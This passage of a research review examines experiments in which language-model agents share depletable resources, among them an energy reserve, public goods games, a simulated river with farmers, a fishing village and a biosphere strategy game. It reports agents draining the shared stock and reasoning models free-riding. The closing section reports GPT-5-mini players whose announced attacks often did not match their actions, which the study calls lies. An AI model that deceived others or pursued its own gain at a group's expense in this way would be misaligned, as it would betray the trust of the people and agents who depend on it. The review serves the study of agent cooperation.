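With faster regrowth, Grok's agents did far more damage than self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.90 would. GPT and Gemini, at 0.630 each, also did much worse than those users. No single discount factor in the calculated range explains a model's behaviour in every condition, but the simple rule fits Grok in all of them.

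The rule also keeps the reserve healthy at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, because the agents then lack no more than the reserve can replace. The good results at those ratios are a useful check that the set-up does not cause depletion by itself. They do not show that the agents were watching the reserve, since agents that ignored it would have done equally well.

The other two models departed from the rule in different ways. In the first twelve rounds at 1.2, following the rule leads to requests averaging 11% above peak replacement, the same as Grok's. GPT's agents requested 4% more than peak replacement, so they apparently held back a little, though not enough. Gemini's agents requested 48% more. They could have been that short of energy only if they had kept part of their surplus out of their own batteries, probably by sending it to the reserve and then asking for it back. The reserve loses 5% of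 everything agents contribute, so this would have been wasteful, but not clearly greedy.

Grok's agents did eventually economise. Once the reserve was empty, the group was short by 11 kWh a night, or more than 100 kWh over the remaining rounds at 1.2, yet it bought only about 28 kWh from the grid. The agents must have switched off most of the remaining demand, so they were able to cut their use but did so only when they had little choice. The study's summary of harms counts grid purchases, deep discharge and lost capacity, but not this lost service.

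### What the agents were told and could see

The prompt gave each agent the private goal of keeping its own supply going, along with instructions to limit both its grid purchases and the demand it switched off. The instructions therefore discouraged the simplest way to preserve the reserve, which was to switch off demand. Selfish behaviour under such a prompt is weak evidence of what a model would do without a goal from the experimenter. But the goal did not require the agents to drain the reserve, since users who pursued a similar goal patiently would have conserved it.

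The prompt also described regrowth misleadingly. According to the instructions, more energy flows in "when the reserve has room", and none when it is full. Inflow does rise as the reserve drains from full to half full, but below half it falls as the reserve empties. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve gains 9.2 kWh when it holds 30 but only 5.1 when it holds 10. An agent that believed the description would expect a depleted reserve to recover faster and see less reason to save.

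The agents could not see one another's past withdrawals, or even that the reserve had been higher the night before. The prompt included a warning that heavy use would reduce future capacity for everyone, and mentioned a safe floor without giving its level. An attentive agent might have compared the forecast inflow with its own needs and guessed that the other three were in the same position, but it would then have had to guess how much they would save.

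The paper's title calls the result a coordination failure, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that poor planning or misunderstood regrowth could equally explain the depletion. They mean that the agents' separate choices led to a bad outcome the agents could have avoided. This is a broader meaning than agents all wanting to hold back but being unable to arrange it.

Simple changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Giving the agents a correct description of regrowth would test whether they had misunderstood it. Putting one agent in charge of the reserve and the needs of all four, as in the first section's single-user test, would rule out both failed coordination and selfishness as causes of any overuse.

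The benchmarks also have limits. Their users follow fixed fractions forever, while the agents could adjust every night and played only 24 rounds. The search for an equilibrium may also have missed other equilibria, including some in which patient users drain the reserve. The planner's result is more robust for its purpose, because a single policy that sustains the reserve is enough to prove that it can be sustained.

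### Does more reasoning help?

If the agents drained the reserve because they planned badly, more reasoning should help. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the runs at 1.2 with a higher reasoning effort, which lets a model work through more steps before it answers. Gemini's average reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

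The Gemini result is the experiment's best evidence for short-sighted planning. Gemini's agents had the same private goal and the same information at both effort settings, so selfish aims cannot explain why they did so much worse at low effort, unless the extra reasoning also changed their aims. Grok's gap at high effort is again almost exactly the gap that the rule of requesting everything produces. Its agents either still did not consider later rounds or considered them and requested the same amounts anyway.

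In GovSim, models that did better on forecasting questions also sustained the resource longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports a similar pattern among agents with equal power. But when one agent dominated the group and information could be misrepresented, models that answered the questions accurately still often lost the resource.

Some earlier experiments suggest that reasoning can make agents less cooperative. In a public goods game, players pay into a shared fund instead of withdrawing from one. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play such a game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group. An agent that contributed c tokens, in a group of N agents that contributed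 C in total, therefore earned

20 − c + 1.6C/N.

When all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token adds 1.6 to the group's earnings but returns about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. Each round, before contributing, the agents chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. They saw the results of the last five rounds but could not talk, and the prompts gave them no goal.

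| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The models in the first four rows, which were not specially trained to reason at length, all contributed more on average than the reasoning models below them. But the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" fits the two o1 models much better than o3-mini. At low and medium effort, o3-mini's agents tended to give a steady middling amount, and their average contribution rose with effort. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each.

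Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a community project in which members made investments, to check whether the wording mattered. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed nearly everything. With o1-mini, the share of very low contributions fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. They describe the core behaviour as unchanged, which seems too strong for a drop of a third. However, a single run with the new prompt can't establish that the wording caused the drop. When they changed the payoffs by using a multiplier of 2.5, which makes contributing more valuable to everyone, o1-mini gave only 1.4 tokens on average, again in a single run.

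The agents' written justifications suggest why the models differed. An o1-mini agent explained that giving nothing would "maximize my own payoff", which is correct if the contribution has no effect on what others do later. But cooperative agents also cited their own payoff in about 85% of their contribution decisions, alongside arguments for cooperation. One Llama agent reasoned that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. In fact, an agent in a full group directly loses about 0.77 on every token it gives. Contributing could still increase its earnings if it brought rewards or encouraged others to give, which the agent also mentioned. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from agents miscalculating their own payoffs.

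This would help reconcile the two experiments. An agent that correctly calculates its own interest gives nothing in a single round of the public goods game, but saves electricity in the energy reserve game if it cares enough about later rounds. Better reasoning about the same selfish goal could therefore hurt the group in one game and help it in the other.

### Later tests of the link

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found a similar effect in a one-round public goods game with four players. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Gemini-2.0-Flash cooperated in 100 and its "thinking" version in 2. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, extended thinking reduced cooperation only from 99 to 93, so a model can reason at length and still cooperate.

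They also made GPT-4o work through a series of steps before choosing, which is closer to a controlled test because the model stays the same. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Such a step adds a selfish aim as well as more thinking, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

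Newer models complicate the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested six set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In one-round dilemmas, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game. As a possible explanation, Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models.

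However, their prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had set no goal. Defection is the correct way to follow that instruction in a one-round game, so it reveals little about a model's own tendencies. Under the same instruction, the prospect of future rounds with the same players raised the average payoff from 7% to 59% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. Reasoning made almost no difference in these repeated games for Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 63% with it and 65% without.

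Reasoning can also lead to cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that shared network resources or competed as firms in a market tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and made clear that one player's gain need not be another's loss. Their written reasoning relied heavily on fairness.

The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than the amount. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, with instructions to aim for long-term reward. In many cases, agents that could see more of the past cooperated less, and asking them to reason in writing often made this worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B playing one game with 80 past rounds in view, the model always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned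 first. Like other agents, it spent much of its written reasoning listing past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples from the public goods game in which the reasoning looked ahead to later rounds. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. In a trust game it had not been trained on, the rate rose from 35% to 100%. The agents' stated goal had not changed, which supports the idea that short-sightedness had been limiting cooperation. But 98% of the training examples also ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead.

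## A river shared by farmers: four ways of modelling the same decision

In the fishing and energy simulations, every agent has the same access to the resource, but along a river the farmer nearest the source takes water first and everyone further down gets what is left. Shi and colleagues simulated such a river and compared four ways of modelling how farmers decide how much water to use. The river, the crops and the fish followed the same equations each time, so differences in the outcome should come mainly from how the farmers decided.

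The setting is a simplified version of the Amu Darya delta in Central Asia. Farmers in the river's basin use more than 90% of the surface water for irrigation, and the flow into the delta varies widely, from 59 cubic kilometres in 1998 to 17 in 2001. Schlüter and Pahl-Wostl (2007) built the original simulation with rule-based farmers in *Mechanisms of Resilience in Common-pool Resource Management Systems*, and Shi and colleagues reused its design and parameters.

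Nine households live along the river, numbered 1 to 9 from upstream to downstream. Each year for 100 years, every household chooses how many fields to irrigate. The water left after household 9 takes its share flows into a lake, where all the households can fish. Fishing takes no time away from farming.

### Upstream gains and downstream losses

In the original model, irrigating a field costs 5 units a year, and a household's living costs are 40. Schlüter and Pahl-Wostl report that the nine households need 72 fully watered fields between them to break even, which implies that each such field yields 10 units. A household therefore earns 5 units per watered field after irrigation costs, and needs eight fields to support itself without fishing.

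Suppose the river carries enough water for 90 fields one year, and no household can irrigate more than 20. If the households share the water equally, they all end the year slightly ahead. If each takes as much as it can in turn, the first four prosper and the last four get nothing.

| Household | Fields, shared equally | Balance for the year | Fields, taken in order | Balance for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
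| 1 to 4 | 10 each | +10 each | 20 each | +60 each |
| 5 | 10 | +10 | 10 | +10 |
| 6 to 9 | 10 each | +10 each | 0 | −40 each |

The nine balances add up to 90 units either way, so within a single year, water use only shifts wealth upstream. In the token game from the first section, each player who takes too much harms all the others and can be harmed by their overuse in turn. Here, household 1 harms the households further down, which cannot harm it in a similar way.

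The group as a whole can lose in other ways. If households 6 to 9 plant fields before they know that no water is coming, they lose 5 units per field. A household that runs out of money cannot plant in the next wet year, so water it could have used for crops flows past its land. And if the households together take too much water, they harm the lake.

Fish larvae drift into the lake from upstream only when enough water arrives in May. Households can catch fish only once the fish are five years old, so leaving water in the river this spring adds nothing to the catch for five years. The households fish in the reverse of the order in which they take water. Household 9 fishes first, up to a fixed target, and household 1 fishes last and gets whatever is left.

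This gives upstream households less reason to hold back than a patient but selfish fisher has in GovSim. If household 1 leaves water in the river, households further down may irrigate with it before it reaches the lake, and if it does reach the lake, the other eight have first claim on the fish. Patience therefore helps only if enough of the other households hold back too.

### The rule-based farmer

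Schlüter and Pahl-Wostl designed their farmers to seek a satisfactory income instead of the largest possible one. In the version that Shi and colleagues used, each farmer looks at last year's harvest and follows one of two instructions:

- If the harvest was below subsistence, irrigate one more field than last year. If savings cannot cover that, irrigate as many fields as they will pay for.
- If the harvest was above subsistence, divide the water expected this year by the amount one field needs, and irrigate that many fields.

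For example, a farmer who irrigated seven fields last year and had a poor harvest will irrigate eight this year, at a cost of 40 units. If the same farmer has only 30 units in savings, they will irrigate six. Schlüter and Pahl-Wostl describe the extra field as a gamble by a farmer who needs income and hopes for more water this year. Farmers whose needs are met don't take the risk.

This rule can produce overuse even when no farmer is trying to get rich. After a dry year, poor farmers try to irrigate more land, even though the harvest may have failed because the land already planted had too little water. The rule has no term for the neighbours' harvests or for the fish, and farmers who follow it don't plan beyond the current season.

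The farmer's estimate of the coming year's water also matters. In the original model, farmers average the flows they have observed, and a memory parameter sets how much older years count, from 0 (only last year counts) to 1 (all past years count equally). Without fishing, households 1 to 3 had high yields whatever the memory parameter, while households 6 to 9 always eventually went out of business. Fishing income helped farmers survive dry years and made the memory parameter matter much less.

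Schlüter and Pahl-Wostl note that something similar happened in the real basin during the drought of 2000 and 2001. Upstream users still received their normal allotment, while downstream users often received less than half of theirs. National authorities officially allocated the water, but regional and local authorities often ignored their orders.

### The language-model farmer

In the generative version, Shi and colleagues replaced the planting rule with a language model. They gave it the role of a farmer and a behavioural profile, a line that sets the farmer's disposition. They also gave it the predicted water supply, the past harvest, the minimum income for subsistence, the water each field needs and the cost of irrigation. The model had to choose the optimal number of fields for the season. They tested three reasoning models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B.

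These are largely the same facts the rule-based farmer uses, so the two versions are easy to compare. But the list leaves out the harvests of downstream households and the state of the lake. A farmer with only this information could care about its neighbours and still not know how much its own fields were harming them.

### Turning the river into a set of games

The other two versions use empirical game-theoretic analysis. Ordinary game theory starts with a description of the players, their choices and what each player gets from each combination of choices. A theorist usually has to simplify heavily to describe anything as complicated as a river this way, and the conclusions then depend on those simplifications, as Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald explain in *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* (2025). Their alternative is to start with a simulation, which can include farmers who differ from one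 another and a resource that responds in complicated ways.

Researchers using this method typically break the system into smaller games, simulate different combinations of choices to estimate their payoffs, and then look for an equilibrium. With two farmers who can each irrigate 0 to 10 fields, there are 121 combinations. With nine farmers there are more than two billion, which is why researchers break the problem up.

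Shi and colleagues modelled the river as a series of games between neighbours, in which household 1 plays against household 2, household 2 against household 3, and so on. Fishing is a separate game that all the households play together. They defined these games in two ways, one using language models throughout and one in which an expert did part of the work.

In the first approach, which they call naive, the language model DeepSeek-V3 read a standardised written description of the simulation and a list of well-known games, such as the public goods game, then proposed which games the households were playing. Shi and colleagues selected the two that fitted the setting. Each year, a language model in the role of a farmer received these two games and the current state of the river, and chose how much to irrigate and fish. The simulation program then calculated the harvests, the fish population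 and each household's budget.

In the expert-guided version, an expert replaced the language model's game with explicit payoff formulas, and a program called Gambit calculated the equilibrium. No language model chose the number of fields, so the result is a benchmark for how self-interested farmers would act under the expert's assumptions.

### The expert's payoff formula

Suppose a farmer plans to irrigate s fields, and f of them actually get irrigated. For the upstream farmer in a pair, f is the smallest of three numbers:

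- the number of fields planned, s
- the number the household can afford, which is its budget divided by the cost per field
- the number the river can supply, which is the available water divided by the water one field needs

The downstream farmer faces the same limits, except that the upstream farmer's fields come out of the water supply first. Each farmer's payoff for the year is then

f × y + F − (f × c + κ) − τ × (s + s′) × s.

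Here y is the harvest per field, F is income from fishing, c is the cost of irrigating a field, κ is the household's fixed living costs, and s′ is the neighbour's planned number of fields. The harvest per field drops to a lower value when the two farmers together irrigate more than a set number of fields, because the crops then lack water.

The last term is a tax on heavy use, which economists call Pigouvian when it is meant to make users pay for the harm they cause others. In the main benchmark τ is 0, so there is no tax. Without it, each fully watered field adds 5 units to a farmer's payoff under the original model's figures. Because the payoff excludes the neighbour's losses, an upstream farmer gains by irrigating as many fields as water, money and the ten-field limit allow, unless an extra field would reduce the harvest on all the farmer's other fields.

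Shi and colleagues describe a farmer with τ = 0 as "purely self-interested", but this farmer is also short-sighted, because the formula counts only one year's income and gives no value to larvae that will become catchable fish five years later. A self-interested farmer who planned further ahead might choose differently, at least if the others were also willing to leave some water.

The method also simplifies how the households affect one another. Households 2 to 8 each play two games, one with each neighbour, and the two games can give different answers. The program picks one answer at random. The resulting plan may not be an equilibrium for the whole river, because a household that knew all nine choices might still do better by changing its own.

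### Who farmed, who fished and who fell into debt

Shi and colleagues also simulated a central authority that decides for everyone. It predicts the water supply from a 20-year average, calculates how many fields that supply can irrigate, and divides them equally among the households.

| Who decides | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rule-based farmers | Upstream households kept farming, and downstream households fished in some periods |
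| Language-model farmers | Upstream households kept farming, in a pattern of activity somewhat like that of the rule-based farmers |
| Language models playing the model-written game | Upstream households kept farming, while downstream households fell deep into debt and had periods with no activity |
| Equilibrium of the expert's game, no tax | Three upstream households grew richer, and the other six were in debt by year 10 |
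| Central authority | All households farmed and fished at first, but both activities later collapsed and only fishing returned, intermittently |

In the equilibrium version, the river could support only the three upstream households. After they had taken their water, not enough remained to irrigate the fields downstream or sustain the adult fish population. Shi and colleagues call this a clear tragedy of the commons. When they added a tax with τ = 0.25, all nine households farmed and fished throughout, and even the poorest finished with more (about 4,042 units) than the richest had without the tax (3,310).

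Without the tax, the upstream households did far better than their neighbours, but over a century they too would have been richer if everyone had used less water. No household could have achieved this by cutting back alone.

The central authority's failure is useful evidence because no one was competing for the water. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse of farming to the authority's wrong predictions of the inflow. At first, the authority assigned so many fields that the fish declined. Later, the river could not supply the fields at all, and households lived on their savings. When water reached the lake again, some fishing resumed, but farming did not recover. The authority's budget included income from crops but not from fish, so it also had no financial reason to protect the lake.

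Poor forecasts also reduced gains in the original simulation. Without fishing, a central authority that used the average of all past flows accumulated about 8,045 units by the end of a 200-year run, compared with 16,581 when it knew the peak month's flow perfectly. An authority that treated every household equally could therefore lose about half the possible gains because it did not know how much water was coming.

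The central authority and the rule-based farmers also use different information. Shi and colleagues gave the authority a 20-year average, while the farmers predicted this year's water from last year's alone. Some of the authority's advantage in total wealth may therefore come from its longer record rather than from central decision-making.

### Why "low" was still too high

The model-written game left downstream households much deeper in debt than the equilibrium of the expert's game did. Shi and colleagues trace the problem to the way the language model had described the choice. It typically offered each farmer two options, a "high" or a "low" number of fields. They give one example of the payoffs, which makes most sense with the upstream farmer's payoff listed first and the options arranged like this:

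| | Downstream chooses low | Downstream chooses high |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream chooses low | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Upstream chooses high | 9, 3 | 5, 2 |

An upstream farmer never does worse by choosing "high". If the downstream farmer expects that, "low" is the better reply because it yields 3 instead of 2. This pair of choices is one of the game's equilibria, and it is a reasonable rough model of a river, where the first farmer takes a lot and the next takes less.

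The farmers go wrong when they turn "low" into a number. Shi and colleagues asked the language models to choose a number of fields from 0 to 10, but the models never chose 0 for "low". When no water is left, 0 is the right answer, and a household that plants even two fields loses 10 units. The households kept paying for irrigation year after year as their budgets shrank, which Shi and colleagues call "almost pathological".

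The payoffs in the example also hide this danger because they are all positive, so a downstream farmer appears to gain something whatever happens. In the simulated river, that farmer can pay for irrigation and harvest nothing. The expert's formula avoids this mistake because it recalculates the payoffs each year from the available water and the household's budget, and it includes 0 as an ordinary choice.

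A household that plants fields it cannot water loses its own money, so it isn't acting selfishly. The overuse comes partly from a poor description of the problem, which one language model wrote and others then followed. A simple way to test how much of the debt the description caused would be to give the farmers a third option, "none".

However, in five of nine matched pairs, the poorest household ended with more debt under the ordinary language-model farmers than under the model-written game. Shi and colleagues formed the pairs by testing both methods with each combination of three language models and three profiles. The deepest debt in any run was 3,874 units with the model-written game and 7,133 with the ordinary farmers. The coarse choice between "high" and "low" is a flaw, but removing the game did not reliably protect the poorest household.

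The expert's version also had an advantage unrelated to how well it described the choice. Its formula limits each household to the fields it can afford, so a household with no money cannot plant. The language-model farmers could evidently keep planting while in debt. To compare the decisions fairly, Shi and colleagues would need to impose the same limit in every version.

### Were the language-model farmers selfish?

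Shi and colleagues write that the language-model farmers' choices "mirror self-interested strategies" and do not account for the social cost. In the plotted run, they saw dynamics similar to those of the equilibrium farmers, even though the prompt did not present the situation as a strategic game. Taken alone, this could suggest that language models tend to act selfishly when running a farm.

But the prompt gave every language-model farmer in the study a behavioural profile: altruistic, balanced or "rational", which described a purely self-interested player. Shi and colleagues do not say in the published article which profile or which of the three language models the plotted farmers used. If the plotted farmers had the rational profile, their self-interested choices show only that they followed instructions.

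The equilibrium farmers' debts stayed fairly small, and the poorest household owed 246 units at the end. In the nine tabulated runs with ordinary language-model farmers, the poorest household owed between 970 and 7,133. None of these runs closely matches the equilibrium result, so we cannot tell which run was plotted from the similarity that Shi and colleagues describe.

Every tabulated run includes a profile, so the results don't show what language-model farmers do by default. To find that out, Shi and colleagues would have had to run the simulation without any profile. A balanced profile is not a substitute, because it is also an instruction about how to weigh one's own interests against those of others, and even the neutral descriptions in the fishing experiments by Shen and colleagues affected the results.

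They also give a single value for each combination of model and profile, without a range or a number of repetitions. They mention repeated runs only when reporting that DeepSeek-V3 consistently identified the two games. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a farmer's choice in one year affects the budget and the fish in later years. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between two results is due to chance.

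Finding that upstream households are rich and downstream households are poor is weak evidence of selfishness. Schlüter and Pahl-Wostl found much the same pattern in 2007 with rule-based farmers who wanted only a satisfactory income and were not fishing. Households at the top of the river take water first, so they can do well under many different decision rules, while water shortages downstream reflect the farmers' position more than their motives.

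Some of the debts point to mistakes instead. If Shi and colleagues kept the original living costs of 40 units a year, a household with no income would owe 4,000 after a century. The household that owed 7,133 must then have lost at least 3,133 more on irrigation that cost more than it brought in, equivalent to planting about six fields every year and harvesting nothing. The farmer in that run had the rational profile, which instructed it to maximise its own gain, and a farmer who did this successfully would have stopped planting.

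A fairer test of selfishness would focus on household 1, which has first access to the water and the least to gain from the lake. Researchers could leave out the profile, tell the farmer how many fields downstream would lose their water, and compare its choices with those it makes when nobody lives downstream. A farmer that irrigated just as much land in both cases would be giving its neighbours' losses no weight. If it cut back only after learning about the households downstream, the original prompt had left out information it needed to show restraint.

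## Language-model agents beside rule-based agents

Two other projects have run rule-based and language-model agents on the same shared resource, as Shi and colleagues did with a simulated river. One simulates a fishing village whose members can punish overfishing. The other is a strategy game in which players build industries and armies while trying not to exhaust the planet.

### A lake with unexplained payoffs

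In most commons games, agents are told how their choices turn into payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) withheld this information from their agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their villagers know how much fish they need to survive and can see how hard others fish and how much they have saved, but they aren't told how the fish reproduce or how effort turns into a catch.

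Each round, a villager chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. If the lake holds R fish, the villager catches

α × e × R,

where α is the efficiency of fishing. The remaining stock then regrows by the logistic rule. The lake holds at most 300 fish, ten villagers share it, and the growth rate is 0.6 in the rich setting and 0.2 in the scarce one. The maximum sustainable yield is therefore 45 fish a round in the rich lake and 15 in the scarce one, or 4.5 and 1.5 per villager.

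Under this rule, villagers who keep their effort constant take a constant share of the stock, so their catch falls as the fish become scarcer. The rich lake can last indefinitely if the group takes less than 37.5% of the fish each round. In the scarce lake, the limit is about 17%.

Villagers also eat a fixed amount each round, and they starve if their savings fall below zero. A run ends when the stock collapses or when the first villager starves, so a short run can result from too little fishing as well as too much.

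Punishment, imitation and voting make up the village's government. A rule-based villager sometimes inspects a random neighbour and may fine one whose catch exceeds the group's limit. The model allows for a cost to the punisher too. Villagers also compare their savings with those of others and tend to copy richer ones. The probability of copying a neighbour is

1 / (1 + exp(−δ × (neighbour's savings − own savings))),

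where δ sets how much wealth matters. If δ were 0.1, for example, a villager would copy a neighbour who had 20 units more with a probability of 88%, and one who had 20 units less with a probability of 12%. Finally, every villager proposes a limit on individual catches, and the median proposal becomes the group's norm.

The language-model villagers read about other villagers' results instead of copying their settings, judge for themselves who deserves punishment, and vote on short written policies.

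### Why the rule-based village needs punishment

When Gupta and colleagues turned off punishment at round 15, the rule-based villagers soon stopped cooperating and depleted the lake faster. The researchers present this result as a check against research on people, in which cooperation also declines without punishment.

The decline follows from the formulas. All villagers fish from the same stock, so whoever puts in more effort always catches more that round. Without fines, the richest villagers tend to be those who have fished hardest, and other villagers copy them. A fine of 10 units, more than two rounds of sustainable catch in the rich lake, can reverse this.

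Gupta and colleagues also compared villagers with altruistic and selfish settings, running each combination 100 times. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the scarce lake. In the rich lake, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, some of which starved because they fished too little.

These results depend more on the designers' choices than they may appear to. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues explain that they chose settings close to the boundary between cooperation and collapse, where punishment would make a difference. They also list the payoff a villager loses by punishing others as zero. If that is correct, the rule-based runs did not test whether villagers would keep enforcing a norm when doing so reduced their own payoff.

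The settings for altruism are puzzling too. According to the text, altruists punish more than selfish villagers, but the listed probabilities of punishing are 0 to 10% for altruists and 40 to 50% for selfish villagers. The altruists' preferred limits are 4 to 8 fish each, well above the 1.5 that the scarce lake can replace. If they conserved that lake, they probably did so because their settings made them fish with less effort, not because they enforced a sustainable limit. Readers can spot such problems because the assumptions in a rule-based model have to be written as numbers.

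### What the language-model villagers did

Gupta and colleagues tested seven language models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. Each villager started with a one-sentence belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They measured survival time and efficiency (the group's catch divided by the maximum sustainable yield).

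| Models | Survival in the scarce lake | Survival in the rich lake | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer with altruistic starts | Often close to 50 rounds, significantly longer than any other model | In the rich lake, steady by rounds 15 to 20, then slightly rising |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Longer with altruistic starts | About 30 rounds, largely regardless of the start | In the rich lake, settled at a lower level |
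| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-32B | Early collapse regardless of the start | Often longer with selfish starts | In the scarce lake, high at first, then a rapid fall as the stock collapsed |

The starting beliefs mattered less than the choice of model. In the rich lake, the model accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival time and the starting beliefs for about 2%. The evidence that selfish starting beliefs helped the smaller models in particular is weak, because the statistical test found no reliable difference between models in the effect of those beliefs.

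Gupta and colleagues conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are more conservative or altruistic than DeepSeek-R1, because their catches settled at a lower level. But a low catch can come from a depleted lake as well as from restraint. In the rich setting, villagers can catch about 29 fish every round whether they leave 240 in the lake or only 60. Efficiency is 0.64 in both cases, although the villagers fish about three times as hard in the second.

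The example group policies in the appendix suggest that GPT-4o's villagers may have been slow to cut back. Both GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's villagers began by recommending maximum effort, saying the lake could sustain it. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had cut the recommended effort to 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o's villagers recommended 0.9 or lower at round 10, 0.8 or lower at round 20, and 0.6 or lower only at round 30. A plot of the fish stock would help show whether GPT-4o's villagers were too cautious or cut back too late.

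Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the government for three of the models. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither imitation nor voting, 17.6 with imitation alone, and 27.1 with voting alone. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for groups that had both, so seeing how well others were doing seems to have shortened survival when groups could vote. This fits the rule-based explanation, in which the most successful neighbour is often the one who fishes hardest.

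Like the discussions in GovSim, voting may have improved the villagers' planning as well as their coordination. It didn't help all models equally. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

With voting alone, groups that started with selfish beliefs lasted 38.2 rounds, while the mixed and altruistic groups together averaged about 21.5. These runs also end when an agent starves, so longer survival does not necessarily mean more restraint.

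### A planet with armies

*An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* (Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues, 2025) uses a game that researchers previously ran with rule-based players. Each player owns black blocks (polluting industry), green blocks (clean industry) and red blocks (military power). All players share a stock of brown blocks (the biosphere). Black and red blocks deplete this stock, although green blocks can offset the damage from red ones. In this version, a player can also use a green block to produce two brown ones.

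Players may attack neighbours and seize their industry. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Otherwise, the game ends when one player has eliminated all the others or, if several survive, at the final turn.

GPT-4o-mini made the players' decisions, guided by up to seven short strategies. A "killer" builds as many red blocks as possible and ignores forecasts of environmental decline. A "green" player never builds black blocks, builds very few red ones and uses its green blocks mostly to restore the biosphere.

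When Bertolotti and colleagues mixed all seven strategies, players using two aggressive strategies survived longest and green players died soonest. But when every player used the green strategy, several survived to the end in all 50 runs.

These strategies leave little for the language model to decide. The green prompt specifies which blocks players should build and when they should attack, so it is close to a rule written in English. Its success shows that the model could follow that rule.

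The runs without a strategy are more informative about the model itself. Several players survived in 38.8% of these runs, and the biosphere collapsed in all the others. No player eliminated all its rivals. Bertolotti and colleagues fairly say that the model sometimes finds a balance spontaneously, but collapse was more common.

Each player received a forecast of the biosphere that extended the recent trend by one to ten turns. In runs without strategies, the forecast covered an average of 7.2 turns for groups that survived and 3.4 for groups that collapsed. Bertolotti and colleagues chose the forecast length at random, so it is unlikely that more cooperative groups happened to get longer forecasts. This is good evidence that short-sighted planning caused some of the collapses.

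### When regrowth is false

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) changed the game so that players could no longer restore the biosphere, but still told them they could. Twenty GPT-5-mini players each started with 5 black, 5 red and 10 green blocks and played for up to 40 turns.

Under the published rules, this starting position uses up 100 brown blocks a turn. If the players did nothing, a biosphere of 2,000 blocks would be gone after 20 turns, while one of 10,000 would still have 60% left after 40. Players could stop the loss by converting all their black blocks to green and keeping no more red blocks than green ones. Even a player who cared about the others had less reason to stop the loss if they believed the biosphere could be rebuilt later.

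Bhandary and colleagues also ran rule-based players with fixed preferences. Seven numbers determined what these players produced, and three determined how they chose targets and how often they attacked. All players in a run had the same randomly chosen preferences. For each language-model experiment, the researchers selected the 1% of rule-based runs that came closest to its resource levels and attack rate.

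The selected runs had similar levels of aggression, opportunism and willingness to take risks, and they reproduced the broad trends among the language-model players. Those trends therefore do not require elaborate reasoning. But the fixed preferences could not explain how the players responded to changes in the prompt.

In exploratory runs, letting players see their neighbours' blocks nearly tripled the number of attacks and raised the share of the biosphere left at the end from 3.5% to 22.6%. With neighbours visible, letting players announce their next attack reduced extinction from 40% of runs to 7%, but the share of players who survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. Eliminating players leaves fewer of them to damage the biosphere, so a better-preserved biosphere doesn't necessarily mean that players showed restraint.

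Even when players had no permission to lie, 44% of their announcements did not match what they did next. With permission, the figure was 65%. Bhandary and colleagues call all of these mismatches lies, although a player that changed its mind would also produce one.

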